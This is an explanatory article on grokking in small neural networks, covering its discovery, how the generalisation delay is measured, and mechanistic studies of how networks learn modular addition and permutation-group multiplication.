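# Grokking: when longer training gives a small neural network new structure, and when it does not

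## What is grokking, and how was it discovered?

Grokking is delayed generalisation. A neural network gets its training examples right early on, fails on other examples of the same task for a long time, and then begins to get those right too, without any change to the data or training procedure. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the effect in *Grokking*, after seeing it in small networks learning tables of arithmetic at OpenAI. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) found 241 articles that cite the 2022 paper and have the word "grokking" in their title or abstract.

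Bertolotti and Cazzola divide a typical run into a memorisation phase, a plateau and a generalisation phase. The plateau is puzzling because training works by reducing the network's error on the training examples, and during the plateau almost none of that error is left.

### The parts of a training run

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples with known answers, calculates the loss (a single number measuring how far the network's outputs are from those answers), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A full pass through the training examples is called an epoch. Experimenters also keep some examples out of training to measure how well the network does on examples it was not trained on. These are called held-out, validation or test data.

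Loss and accuracy measure different things. Suppose a task has 97 possible answers, and the network outputs a probability for each. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over the examples. It is 0 if the network is certain of the right answer, about 4.6 if it spreads probability evenly over all 97, and higher still if it is confidently wrong. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the right answer has the highest probability. The probability on the right answer can therefore rise for a long time without changing accuracy, then become the highest on many examples at nearly the same moment.

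A network overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, much as a wiggly line can pass through every dot on a chart and miss the next dot badly. The textbook remedy is to stop training once the held-out loss starts to rise. Another remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In the form that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, recommend, the update reads

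new weight = (1 − λ) × old weight − learning rate × gradient

where λ is the fraction removed, the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises, and the learning rate sets the length of the step. A weight that the training data does nothing to sustain fades away: with λ at 0.001, about 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps. Weight decay therefore pulls down the weight norm, the overall size of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

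Most networks in this field are small versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols called tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through layers in which the positions exchange information, then outputs a probability for every possible next token.

The tasks are mostly arithmetic modulo a number, where counting wraps around as on a clock face. For example, modulo 12, 11 + 2 = 1. Division also works if the modulus is prime. Modulo 97, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97.

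### The 2022 experiment

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two researchers at OpenAI, discovered grokking by accident. They wanted to know how many example sums a network needs before it can add any two numbers, but their networks memorised the sums and failed on new ones. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that the pair then mistakenly left some runs going for days rather than hours, and came back to networks that could add. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* reports that Alethea Power, who led the team, told a conference in September 2022 that a colleague had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop the training. The team took the name from the science-fiction author Robert A. Heinlein, whose verb "to grok" means to understand something so thoroughly that one becomes part of it.

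For the published study, Power and colleagues built tables of binary operations, which take two inputs and return one output. They trained a network on a random share of the equations in a table and tested it on the rest, a task they compare to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. Each equation was a string of five tokens (first input, operation sign, second input, equals sign, answer), and they calculated loss and accuracy only on the answer.

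The tokens were arbitrary labels. The network never received a number as digits, and nothing in the token for 5 indicated that it comes after 4, so the network could learn any order among the numbers only from the equations. Some operations that look different to a person are therefore the same task for the network. For example, multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97 is addition modulo 96 with the labels shuffled. Division and subtraction are related in the same way, and Power and colleagues found that they needed about the same amount of training data.

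Their transformer had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the tokens. The best-known run used division modulo 97. With 97 possible numerators and 96 nonzero denominators, there are 9,312 equations, and the team trained the network on half of them, 4,656. That leaves more than 80 weights per training equation, ample room to store each answer separately. In another test, the team replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers taken at random from other equations, and every network still reached 100% accuracy on its training data, including the wrong answers. These networks could therefore fit their training data without finding a rule.

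In the division run, training accuracy was near perfect before step 1,000. Held-out accuracy stayed around chance, about 1%, until roughly step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. If the run used the study's usual batch of 512 equations, the network had been through its training set about 110 times when it fitted the data and about 110,000 times when it generalised. (Power and colleagues write that held-out accuracy began to rise after 1,000 times as many steps as the fit had taken. The step counts they give with the plot come to about 100 times for the first rise and 1,000 times for near-perfect accuracy.)

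While held-out accuracy stayed flat, held-out loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000, meaning that the network was assigning less and less probability to the right answers to unseen equations. The loss then fell. This curve resembles double descent, in which held-out error falls, rises and falls again as a network grows or trains for longer. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) showed that effect in a variety of tasks. Power and colleagues suspected that grokking is a separate effect, because their second descent came so long after the network fit the training data and because held-out accuracy never dipped along the way.

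Power and colleagues trained the network in this famous division run with Adam, a common optimiser, without any weight decay, and gave it ten times their normal number of steps to show how late generalisation can begin. For most of their other experiments they used AdamW, Loshchilov and Hutter's variant of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step, with weight decay set to 1 and a limit of 100,000 steps. Standard software multiplies that setting by the learning rate, here 0.001, so each step removes a thousandth of every weight. Weight decay greatly reduced how much data the networks needed, but grokking does not require it, since the network in the division run grokked without it.

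A long plateau before generalisation was typical when the training set was close to the smallest that let the network generalise within the allotted steps. With more data, the training and held-out curves tended to rise together. On a few operations, the network never generalised, even with 95% of the table in the training set.

The team measured the effect of data most closely on a different table, the products in the permutation group S5. Its elements are the 120 ways of reordering five objects, and the product of two elements is the result of doing one reordering after the other, so the full table has 14,400 equations. When the training set held between about 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point (144 equations) increased the median number of training steps needed to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%.

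These increases compound, so training on five percentage points less of the data, or 720 fewer equations, multiplies the training time by between 1.4⁵ and 1.5⁵, or about 5.4 to 7.6. Power and colleagues give this rate only for a range five points wide, so it should not be extrapolated much further down. In the same experiments, the time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, fell as the training set shrank, so nearly all the extra time was spent on the plateau. In most machine learning, a smaller training set makes the final result worse, but here, within limits, the final accuracy stayed at 100% and training took more computation.

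### Measuring the delay

The definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, rests on two moments: t_train, when the network first reaches near-perfect accuracy on the training data, and t_test, when it first does so on held-out data. Grokking means that t_test is much larger than t_train. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, turn the gap into a quantity, the generalisation delay:

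delay = max(0, t_test − t_train)

Song and Ye measure the delay in epochs, while Power and colleagues measure it in steps, with a delay of nearly a million steps in their division run. The measured delay can also change if the threshold for near-perfect accuracy moves from 95% to 99%. Song and Ye require 99% on the training data but only 98% on the held-out data, because some of their runs stayed just above 98% for many epochs before catching up, and they did not want to count that as grokking.

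There is no agreed minimum for how long the delay has to be. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that the definition of grokking has never been strict. Researchers tend to call a run more grokking-like if the delay is long, training accuracy is near perfect and the late rise in test accuracy is abrupt.

A run can also miss the threshold for good. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, handle this by setting the time to a threshold to infinity if the run never reaches it. With that convention a network that fits its training data has one of three outcomes:

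| Outcome | Delay | What the curves look like |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate generalisation | zero | held-out accuracy reaches its threshold no later than training accuracy |
| Delayed generalisation (grokking) | positive and finite | a plateau, then a late rise |
| No generalisation | infinite | training accuracy is near perfect, held-out accuracy stays below the threshold |

A network can generalise immediately even when it is large enough to memorise its training data. Song and Ye trained transformers of different sizes on modular division, and some showed no delay even though, by their estimate, they had more than enough capacity to store the training answers. The smallest networks fitted neither the training data nor the held-out data, so they had no delay to measure.

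The two lower rows of the table are hard to tell apart in practice, because every experiment ends at some point. In the division run, held-out accuracy was still barely above chance at step 100,000, the study's normal limit, so anyone who stopped there would have recorded "no generalisation". A failed run shows only that the network did not generalise within the steps it was trained for, unless there is also a proof that it never would.

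### Higher accuracy without new structure

The late jump in the curve does not by itself show that the network finds the rule at that moment, although the name "grokking" encourages that reading. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) produced the same jump in a model that has no internal features to reorganise. A fixed linear rule generates the targets, and a second linear function learns to match them by adjusting one weight per input. Levi and colleagues count an output as correct if its squared error is below a small threshold.

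Both losses in this model fall smoothly towards zero if there are more training examples than inputs. The training loss is always lower because training reduces it directly. Late in the run, the held-out loss is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − √r)², where r is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. With 1,000 inputs and about 1,100 examples, r is 0.9 and the factor is roughly 380. The training loss therefore drops below the threshold well before the held-out loss does. A plot of accuracy shows this as an early rise in training accuracy and, after a wait, a rise in held-out accuracy. The late jump comes from how the experimenters score the outputs, since nothing happens inside the model at that moment.

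Other work confirms that delayed generalisation does not require a deep network. In *To Grok Grokking* (2026), Xu, Vardi and Safran proved that it occurs in ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and that training settings can lengthen or remove the delay. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also reports it in Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict from the similarity between examples.

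Gning and Dohmatob study a slightly richer model, which can learn the right feature before it scores well on held-out data. One input feature determines the answer, and hundreds of others are pure noise that the model can still use to fit the training examples. Held-out accuracy depends only on the strength of the useful feature in the output divided by the norm of the weights on the noise. This ratio must reach about 1.64 for 95% accuracy, and it can get there because the useful part grows or because the noise weights shrink. When there are nearly as many noise features as training examples, the useful part almost finishes growing first, and the late jump in accuracy comes from the noise weights shrinking.

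These deliberately simple models show what an accuracy curve can fail to show, but they don't establish what happens in a transformer. A scoring effect alone doesn't explain the division run, because its held-out loss rose for most of the plateau before falling, which the smooth decline in the linear model does not reproduce. The network also answers nearly all of 4,656 unseen equations, each with 97 possible answers, so it must be computing division in some way rather than looking the answers up. The accuracy curve doesn't reveal what that computation is or when it formed, since parts of it may have been in place long before they were strong enough to change an answer. Structure here means an internal representation or computation that follows the rule of the task. To find it, researchers have to look inside the network, or alter its parts and check which answers go wrong.

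## What has the network learned once it generalises?

A network that has grokked modular addition represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked this out by reverse-engineering a small transformer. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, and it generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

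The transformer has one layer. An attention step gathers information about both inputs at the position that produces the answer, and 512 neurons then process it. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network then scores each of the 113 candidate answers, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities.

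### Adding by rotation

If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced equally around a circle, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. Adding these angles gives 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees. That is the position of 1, which matches the sum of 3 and 5 modulo 7.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, the two coordinates of a point on the circle. Let w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number, the frequency. With k = 1, counting from 0 to p goes around the circle once, and with k = 2 it goes around twice. To add a and b, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

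1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. Give each candidate answer c the score
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

If c is the right answer, a+b−c is a multiple of p, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest value a cosine can take.

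For 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the lookup gives (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5. The identities turn these into (0.62, 0.78), which are the coordinates of 1. The candidates then score as follows:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
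| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.38, because 0 and 2 are next to it on the circle. Those neighbours are further away at frequency 2, so adding the scores from that frequency raises the lead to 1.60. Doubling the scores from frequency 1 would have raised it only to 0.75. Adding frequency 3 as well brings the right answer's score to 3.00 and every wrong answer's score to −0.50.

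With a larger modulus, a single frequency does much worse. Modulo 113, whichever frequency the network uses, two wrong answers score 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. To make the right answer ten times as probable as either of them, the network would have to multiply all its scores by about 1,500, which takes large weights that weight decay shrinks. Nanda and colleagues show how other frequencies solve the problem. A candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. Their network uses five frequencies, and if these are weighted equally, the candidate's total score is about 1.4 and the right answer's is 5.

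### The evidence in one transformer

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform to the table of weights that encodes the input numbers. The transform splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies, and a list of 113 values has 56 frequencies. Only six had any appreciable size in the table. The later parts of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The waves also appeared where they should if the network uses this algorithm. The matrix that turns neuron outputs into scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Projecting the neuron outputs onto the ten matching directions gave close approximations to cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance. Most neurons responded to just one frequency.

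Step 2 requires multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b, which attention can do. Each of this network's four parallel attention heads weights the information from each input and adds up the results. In two of the heads, both the weight and the information followed waves of the same frequency, so their product contained the terms used in the identities.

Periodic weights could still be a by-product that the network doesn't use. To check this, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the loss over all 12,769 sums or the held-out part of them:

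| What remains | Loss |
|---|---|
| The whole network | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the five frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only the ten wave directions in the neuron outputs | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Everything in the neuron outputs except those ten directions | 5.27 |

Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so without the waves the network does worse than uniform guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the others did no harm. The improvements in the second and third rows are tiny in absolute terms, since the whole network already assigns almost all the probability to the right answer, but they show that what the algorithm leaves out is noise.

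Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used three or four frequencies each, and mostly different ones. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the random starting weights decide which frequencies a two-layer network adopts. The training method also affects how many frequencies a network relies on. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that learned addition modulo 31 with the standard method needed 6.7 input frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy, while networks trained with another learning rule, DFC, needed 9.3.

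The same kind of solution appears in models other than the original transformer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that grokked addition with numbers shown as pictures. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) proved that a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between examples and uses no neural network, can arrive at an equivalent of the Fourier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a circuit of this kind in a transformer that learned modular multiplication. The circuit orders the numbers around the circle by their discrete logarithm, the function that turns modular multiplication into addition.

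### Weights written down by hand

A stricter way to test an explanation of how a network works is to build the network from it. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) gave a formula for every weight of a network that adds modulo p. The network has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs, and no attention.

For inputs n and m, hidden neuron k computes

[cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)]²

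where φ₁ and φ₂ are phases, which shift the waves along. Squaring a sum produces a product of its two terms, and the product of two cosines contains a cosine of the sum of their angles. So the hidden layer produces a wave in n+m, along with unwanted waves in 2n, 2m and n−m. The output layer multiplies each neuron by a wave in the candidate answer q, with a third phase φ₃.

The formula works only if φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ for every neuron. The waves in n+m−q are then all in phase and add to a large value at the right answer. The unwanted waves keep random phases, so they largely cancel when there are many neurons. Extra neurons therefore repeat the same frequencies with other phases, which makes the cancellation more complete but adds no new features.

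Gromov then trained networks of this kind and compared them with the formula. Their weights became periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around zero, although nothing in the training procedure refers to phases. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula does, because training can tune the phases, which are random in the formula. Their weights were less purely periodic than the formula's, but more training and data narrowed the gap. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports a similar match for sums of four numbers.

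### The clock and the pizza

Removing some frequencies, or keeping only some, shows that a network depends on certain waves but not how it combines them, and there is more than one way to combine them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention weights, so its attention could not multiply the two inputs. Both versions placed the numbers on circles and learned to add.

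The transformer with ordinary attention used the algorithm from Nanda and colleagues, under the name "clock". The one with constant attention took the average of the two input points instead, which lies inside the circle. If two pairs of numbers have the same sum, their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The circle thus divides into thin slices, as in a pizza, and the slice that holds the midpoint gives the answer. This "pizza" algorithm needs only an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can supply, and no multiplication. Its scores are

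|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are on the circle, and shrinks as they approach opposite sides, because their midpoint then approaches the centre, where all the slices meet.

Modulo 7, for example, the sums 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At frequency 1, a clock gives this answer a score of 1.00 for every sum, while a pizza gives it 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. On a twelve-hour face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so a single pizza can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. The remedy is again to use several frequencies, because two numbers that are opposite each other at one frequency may not be at another.

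Zhong and colleagues tested for this distinction by measuring how much the score of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a−b, relative to its variation overall. The ratio is near 0 if a−b explains the score and near 1 if it doesn't. It was 0.17 for the transformer with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. When they cut the constant-attention network down to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

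A good fit alone is weak evidence, since even the wrong formula explains three quarters of the variance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* shows the same problem with artificial data, where clock-type waves explain 81% of the variance in pure pizza scores, and pizza-type waves also explain much of the variance in pure clock scores. The paper's own networks had ratios of at least 0.976 on the test from Zhong and colleagues, far from those expected of the pizza algorithm.

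The algorithm a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues found sharp switches between the clock and pizza algorithms as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. Many networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. Perfect accuracy on modular addition therefore doesn't show which algorithm a network has learned, even if the training data are the same.

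### Matrices or cosets

Researchers disagree more sharply about S5, the 120 reorderings of five objects. Like modular addition, S5 is a group, a set whose elements combine by a rule and each have an inverse that undoes them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed one algorithm for all finite groups.

The algorithm uses a group representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network would look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). If c is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), and the algorithm reduces to the clock.

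In a network that had grokked S5, Chughtai and colleagues found traces of two representations. The sign representation is a single number, +1 if a reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Scores predicted from these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and removing the rest didn't change the loss. Removing the part of the hidden layer that corresponds to ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. The set of representations varied across networks trained from 50 random starts, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the algorithm is universal but the matrices it uses can differ between networks.

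Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same type of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network sorts the reorderings into batches called cosets, and the only matrix it multiplies is the single number for the sign. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 reorderings that leave object 5 in place. Its cosets divide the whole group into equal-sized batches, here five sets of reorderings, one for each place object 5 can go.

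One neuron, for example, tests whether object 5 ends up in place 1 after two reorderings. This happens if the first reordering moves object 5 to the place from which the second fills place 1. The neuron adds two numbers. The first is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where the first reordering puts object 5. The second is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which place the second reordering fills place 1 from. The sum is zero when the places match and nonzero otherwise. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect the remaining mismatches. A positive output from either neuron rules out the placement, and 25 such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any reordering.

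Much of the evidence fits both accounts because, for the standard representation, the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) equals the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. A network that counts matching placements would therefore give the same scores as one that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices, apart from a constant. The results of the 25 tests are also the entries of a 5 × 5 matrix for ab, which a change of coordinates turns into the standard representation plus a constant. So finding ρ(ab) in the hidden layer doesn't prove that the network computed it by multiplying matrices.

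Stander and colleagues therefore looked for predictions on which the accounts differ. Over 99.2% of the neurons in their 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6 (the reorderings of six objects) took values that line up with the cosets of some subgroup. They then altered the S5 networks:

- Reversing the sign of the contribution from one input, which stops the two values from cancelling, reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 0%. Reversing both signs left accuracy at 100%.
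- Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, so that every mismatch gives a positive output, kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss.

Stander and colleagues' coset account predicts the lower loss, and they see no reason to expect it if the network multiplies matrices. Their account is better supported on S5 and S6 in networks with one hidden layer.

The coset account doesn't replace the matrix account everywhere. The numbers modulo a prime such as 113 have no subgroups apart from zero alone and the whole group, so exact cosets can't explain how a network adds them. Chughtai and colleagues also ran a broader study, which included transformers and seven groups in all, but their evidence is more open to other interpretations.

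*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different circuits for addition share a single abstract algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* describes a unification from the same year as an "approximate CRT", after the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. The comparison fits the worked example above, where each frequency narrows the answer to a few candidates and only the combination identifies one. At that level of description, clocks and pizzas differ in how they narrow down the candidates. The proposal concerns addition, so it doesn't settle how networks multiply elements of S5.

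### When a pattern counts as structure

A network can contain an orderly pattern without generalising. In the main S5 network from Chughtai and colleagues, the sign representation appeared around epoch 250 and the standard representation only around epoch 50,000. The sign follows a true rule of the group, since two even or two odd reorderings always combine to make an even one. But it only narrows the 120 candidates to 60, so for most of the run the network had correct structure that couldn't, on its own, lift accuracy above one in 60.

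Some patterns contribute little even in a network that generalises. The pizza network had three extra circles in its embeddings (the lists of numbers that encode the inputs). They were as neat as the three main ones, so a picture of the embeddings would not show which circles matter. The main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the extra ones alone gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles form early to compensate for weaknesses in the main ones, and that weight decay later removes most of their influence.

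A network can reach high accuracy on unseen examples after learning only part of the structure. When Gromov trained a network on n² + m² + nm modulo 97, it reached about 97% accuracy on held-out data, but its held-out loss stayed far above its training loss. He concluded that it had not learned all the right features.

The result also depends on when the network is measured. In the single-author preprint *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions they use. The rank kept falling for tens of thousands of steps after the networks had generalised. At the moment of generalisation, it was 3 to 5 times its final value in networks without attention, and 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer.

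Researchers can show that a network trained on modular addition has new structure. Its random starting weights spread over all frequencies, while its trained weights concentrate on periodic patterns, and in the transformer from Nanda and colleagues the answers depend on a handful of these patterns. The structure is new in the sense that training builds it up, although the starting weights can already favour some frequencies over others. Showing whether the network uses the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm takes a further test, on which the two algorithms give different results. These tests on the finished network don't show when the structure formed. Nanda and colleagues found that much of it forms while held-out accuracy is still low.

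## What changes inside the network during the plateau?

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed builds its rotation algorithm gradually, over thousands of epochs in which it still fails on unseen sums. Held-out accuracy jumps only at the end of this process. Because accuracy doesn't show the earlier changes, they looked for progress measures, which are quantities computed from the network that change steadily while held-out accuracy does not.

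### Two progress measures and three phases

The finished network's answers depend on five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier versions of the same network, split their scores into waves, and removed some of the waves before calculating the loss. This gave them two measures:

- Restricted loss keeps only the waves in a+b at the five final frequencies, along with a constant. It is low if the rotation algorithm can already answer on its own.
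- Excluded loss removes the five frequencies, keeps everything else, and covers only the training examples. It is low if the network can answer them without the algorithm, that is, from memory. Memorised answers should spread over all frequencies, so losing five of them should do little harm.

Training then splits into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Held-out loss |
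|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

Circuit formation takes up most of the plateau. The training loss stays flat during this phase, but removing the five frequencies harms the network's performance more and more. The network is gradually replacing memorised answers with the algorithm on sums it already gets right. The sum of the squared weights also falls, which led Nanda and colleagues to suspect that weight decay drives the replacement.

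During cleanup, weight decay removes the remaining memorised answers. The sum of the squared weights drops sharply, and the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. Held-out accuracy jumps only in this phase, after the algorithm has formed. Restricted loss starts to fall before held-out loss does, which suggests that the rest of the network interferes with the algorithm. The memorising part can't produce the right answer to an unseen sum, but its scores can still outweigh the algorithm's.

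Nanda and colleagues could calculate these measures only in hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier versions of the network. At epoch 5,000, nobody would have known which five frequencies to keep, and networks with different random starting weights settle on different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also write that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

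### How accuracy can hide progress

A small example shows how much improvement accuracy can miss. Suppose a network's probabilities for one unseen sum change as follows:

| Point in training | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Loss | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early plateau | 0.01 | 0.90 | 4.61 | no |
| Middle of the plateau | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.90 | no |
| End of the plateau | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.92 | no |
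| Just afterwards | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.82 | yes |

Accuracy does not change when the right answer becomes 40 times as probable, because a wrong answer still has a higher probability, 0.45. A further rise of 0.04 then makes the right answer the most probable one, and accuracy jumps if this happens for many sums at once.

In this example, the held-out loss would show the progress. But in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, held-out loss also stayed high during circuit formation. Restricted loss could detect the change because it leaves out the memorising part of the network.

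### Ruling out a lucky find

Another possible and simpler explanation for a long plateau is that training wanders at random among the many settings of the weights that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. Nanda and colleagues attribute a suggestion of this kind to Beren Millidge, who wrote about grokking in 2022. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* on sparse parity, a task that a network seems able to solve only by chance.

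Each input is a list of n values, all +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k positions matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. If the values in the three relevant positions are −1, +1 and −1, the answer is +1, whatever the other 47 values are. A guessed triple that includes two of the three relevant positions predicts the answer correctly half the time, no better than one that includes none, so accuracy doesn't show when a guess is close.

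Barak and colleagues trained many types of network on this task, mostly with new random examples at every step. Most of the learning curves stayed flat for a long time and then changed rapidly. These runs are not grokking in the strict sense, because there is no fixed training set to memorise. When the team used small, fixed training sets and weight decay, however, grokking reliably appeared. Several results count against blind search:

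- Blind search is most likely to succeed on its very first try and less likely at each later one. In a million runs, none finished much earlier than the median.
- Runs with the same starting weights took similar times even if they trained on different random examples. Most of the variation came from the starting weights.
- If neurons were searching independently, making the network wider would keep speeding up the search. In practice, the gain levelled off in wide networks. Running many copies and keeping the fastest would not help much either, since no run finishes unusually early.
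- On small problems, the training time grew roughly as a power of n, with a larger power for larger k. A random start lies near the solution with a probability that shrinks exponentially as n grows, so blind search among the weights should take far longer.

The gradient favours the relevant inputs from the start, so the network can avoid a blind search. Barak and colleagues calculated that, for one neuron whose weights all start at 1, the gradients for relevant and irrelevant inputs differ in size by an amount of order n^(−(k−1)/2), which is on the order of 1/50 when n = 50 and k = 3. Training amplifies this small difference step by step.

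To track this amplification, they measured the furthest any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew gradually while loss and accuracy were flat. It behaved differently in a network trained on random answers, so it didn't just reflect weights drifting over time.

A simplified network shows how steady amplification can produce a jump. Barak and colleagues designed one with an equation for the growth of each useful weight. For k = 3 and equal starting weights, the equation is

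rate of growth of w = w²

A weight that starts at 1 takes half a unit of time to reach 2, another quarter to reach 4 and another eighth to reach 8. The weights on irrelevant inputs don't change, and the output is mostly noise until the useful weights outgrow them. Barak and colleagues proved that for large n, such a network spends nearly all its time before success with an error rate of at least 49%, when guessing would give 50%. This version of training involves no randomness, so chance can't explain the late jump.

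The result shows that a flat curve is not evidence that the network is wandering randomly, but it doesn't show that the network makes progress during every plateau. In the modular-addition transformer, the two progress measures also suggest steady change.

### Does the choice of metric create the jump?

The linear model from Levi and colleagues jumped in accuracy only because of how they scored its outputs. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made a similar objection to reports that language models suddenly gain abilities as they get larger. They compared models of different sizes, but their argument also applies to a single network during training.

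If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens completely right with probability

accuracy = p^L

For a five-token answer, raising p, the probability of getting each token right, from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts accuracy from 3% to 59%, so a steady improvement per token looks like a sudden gain. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family of language models. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring the whole answer to match, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smaller models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled as emergent appeared under one of two metrics, which required either an exact match with the target or the highest probability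 on the right option.

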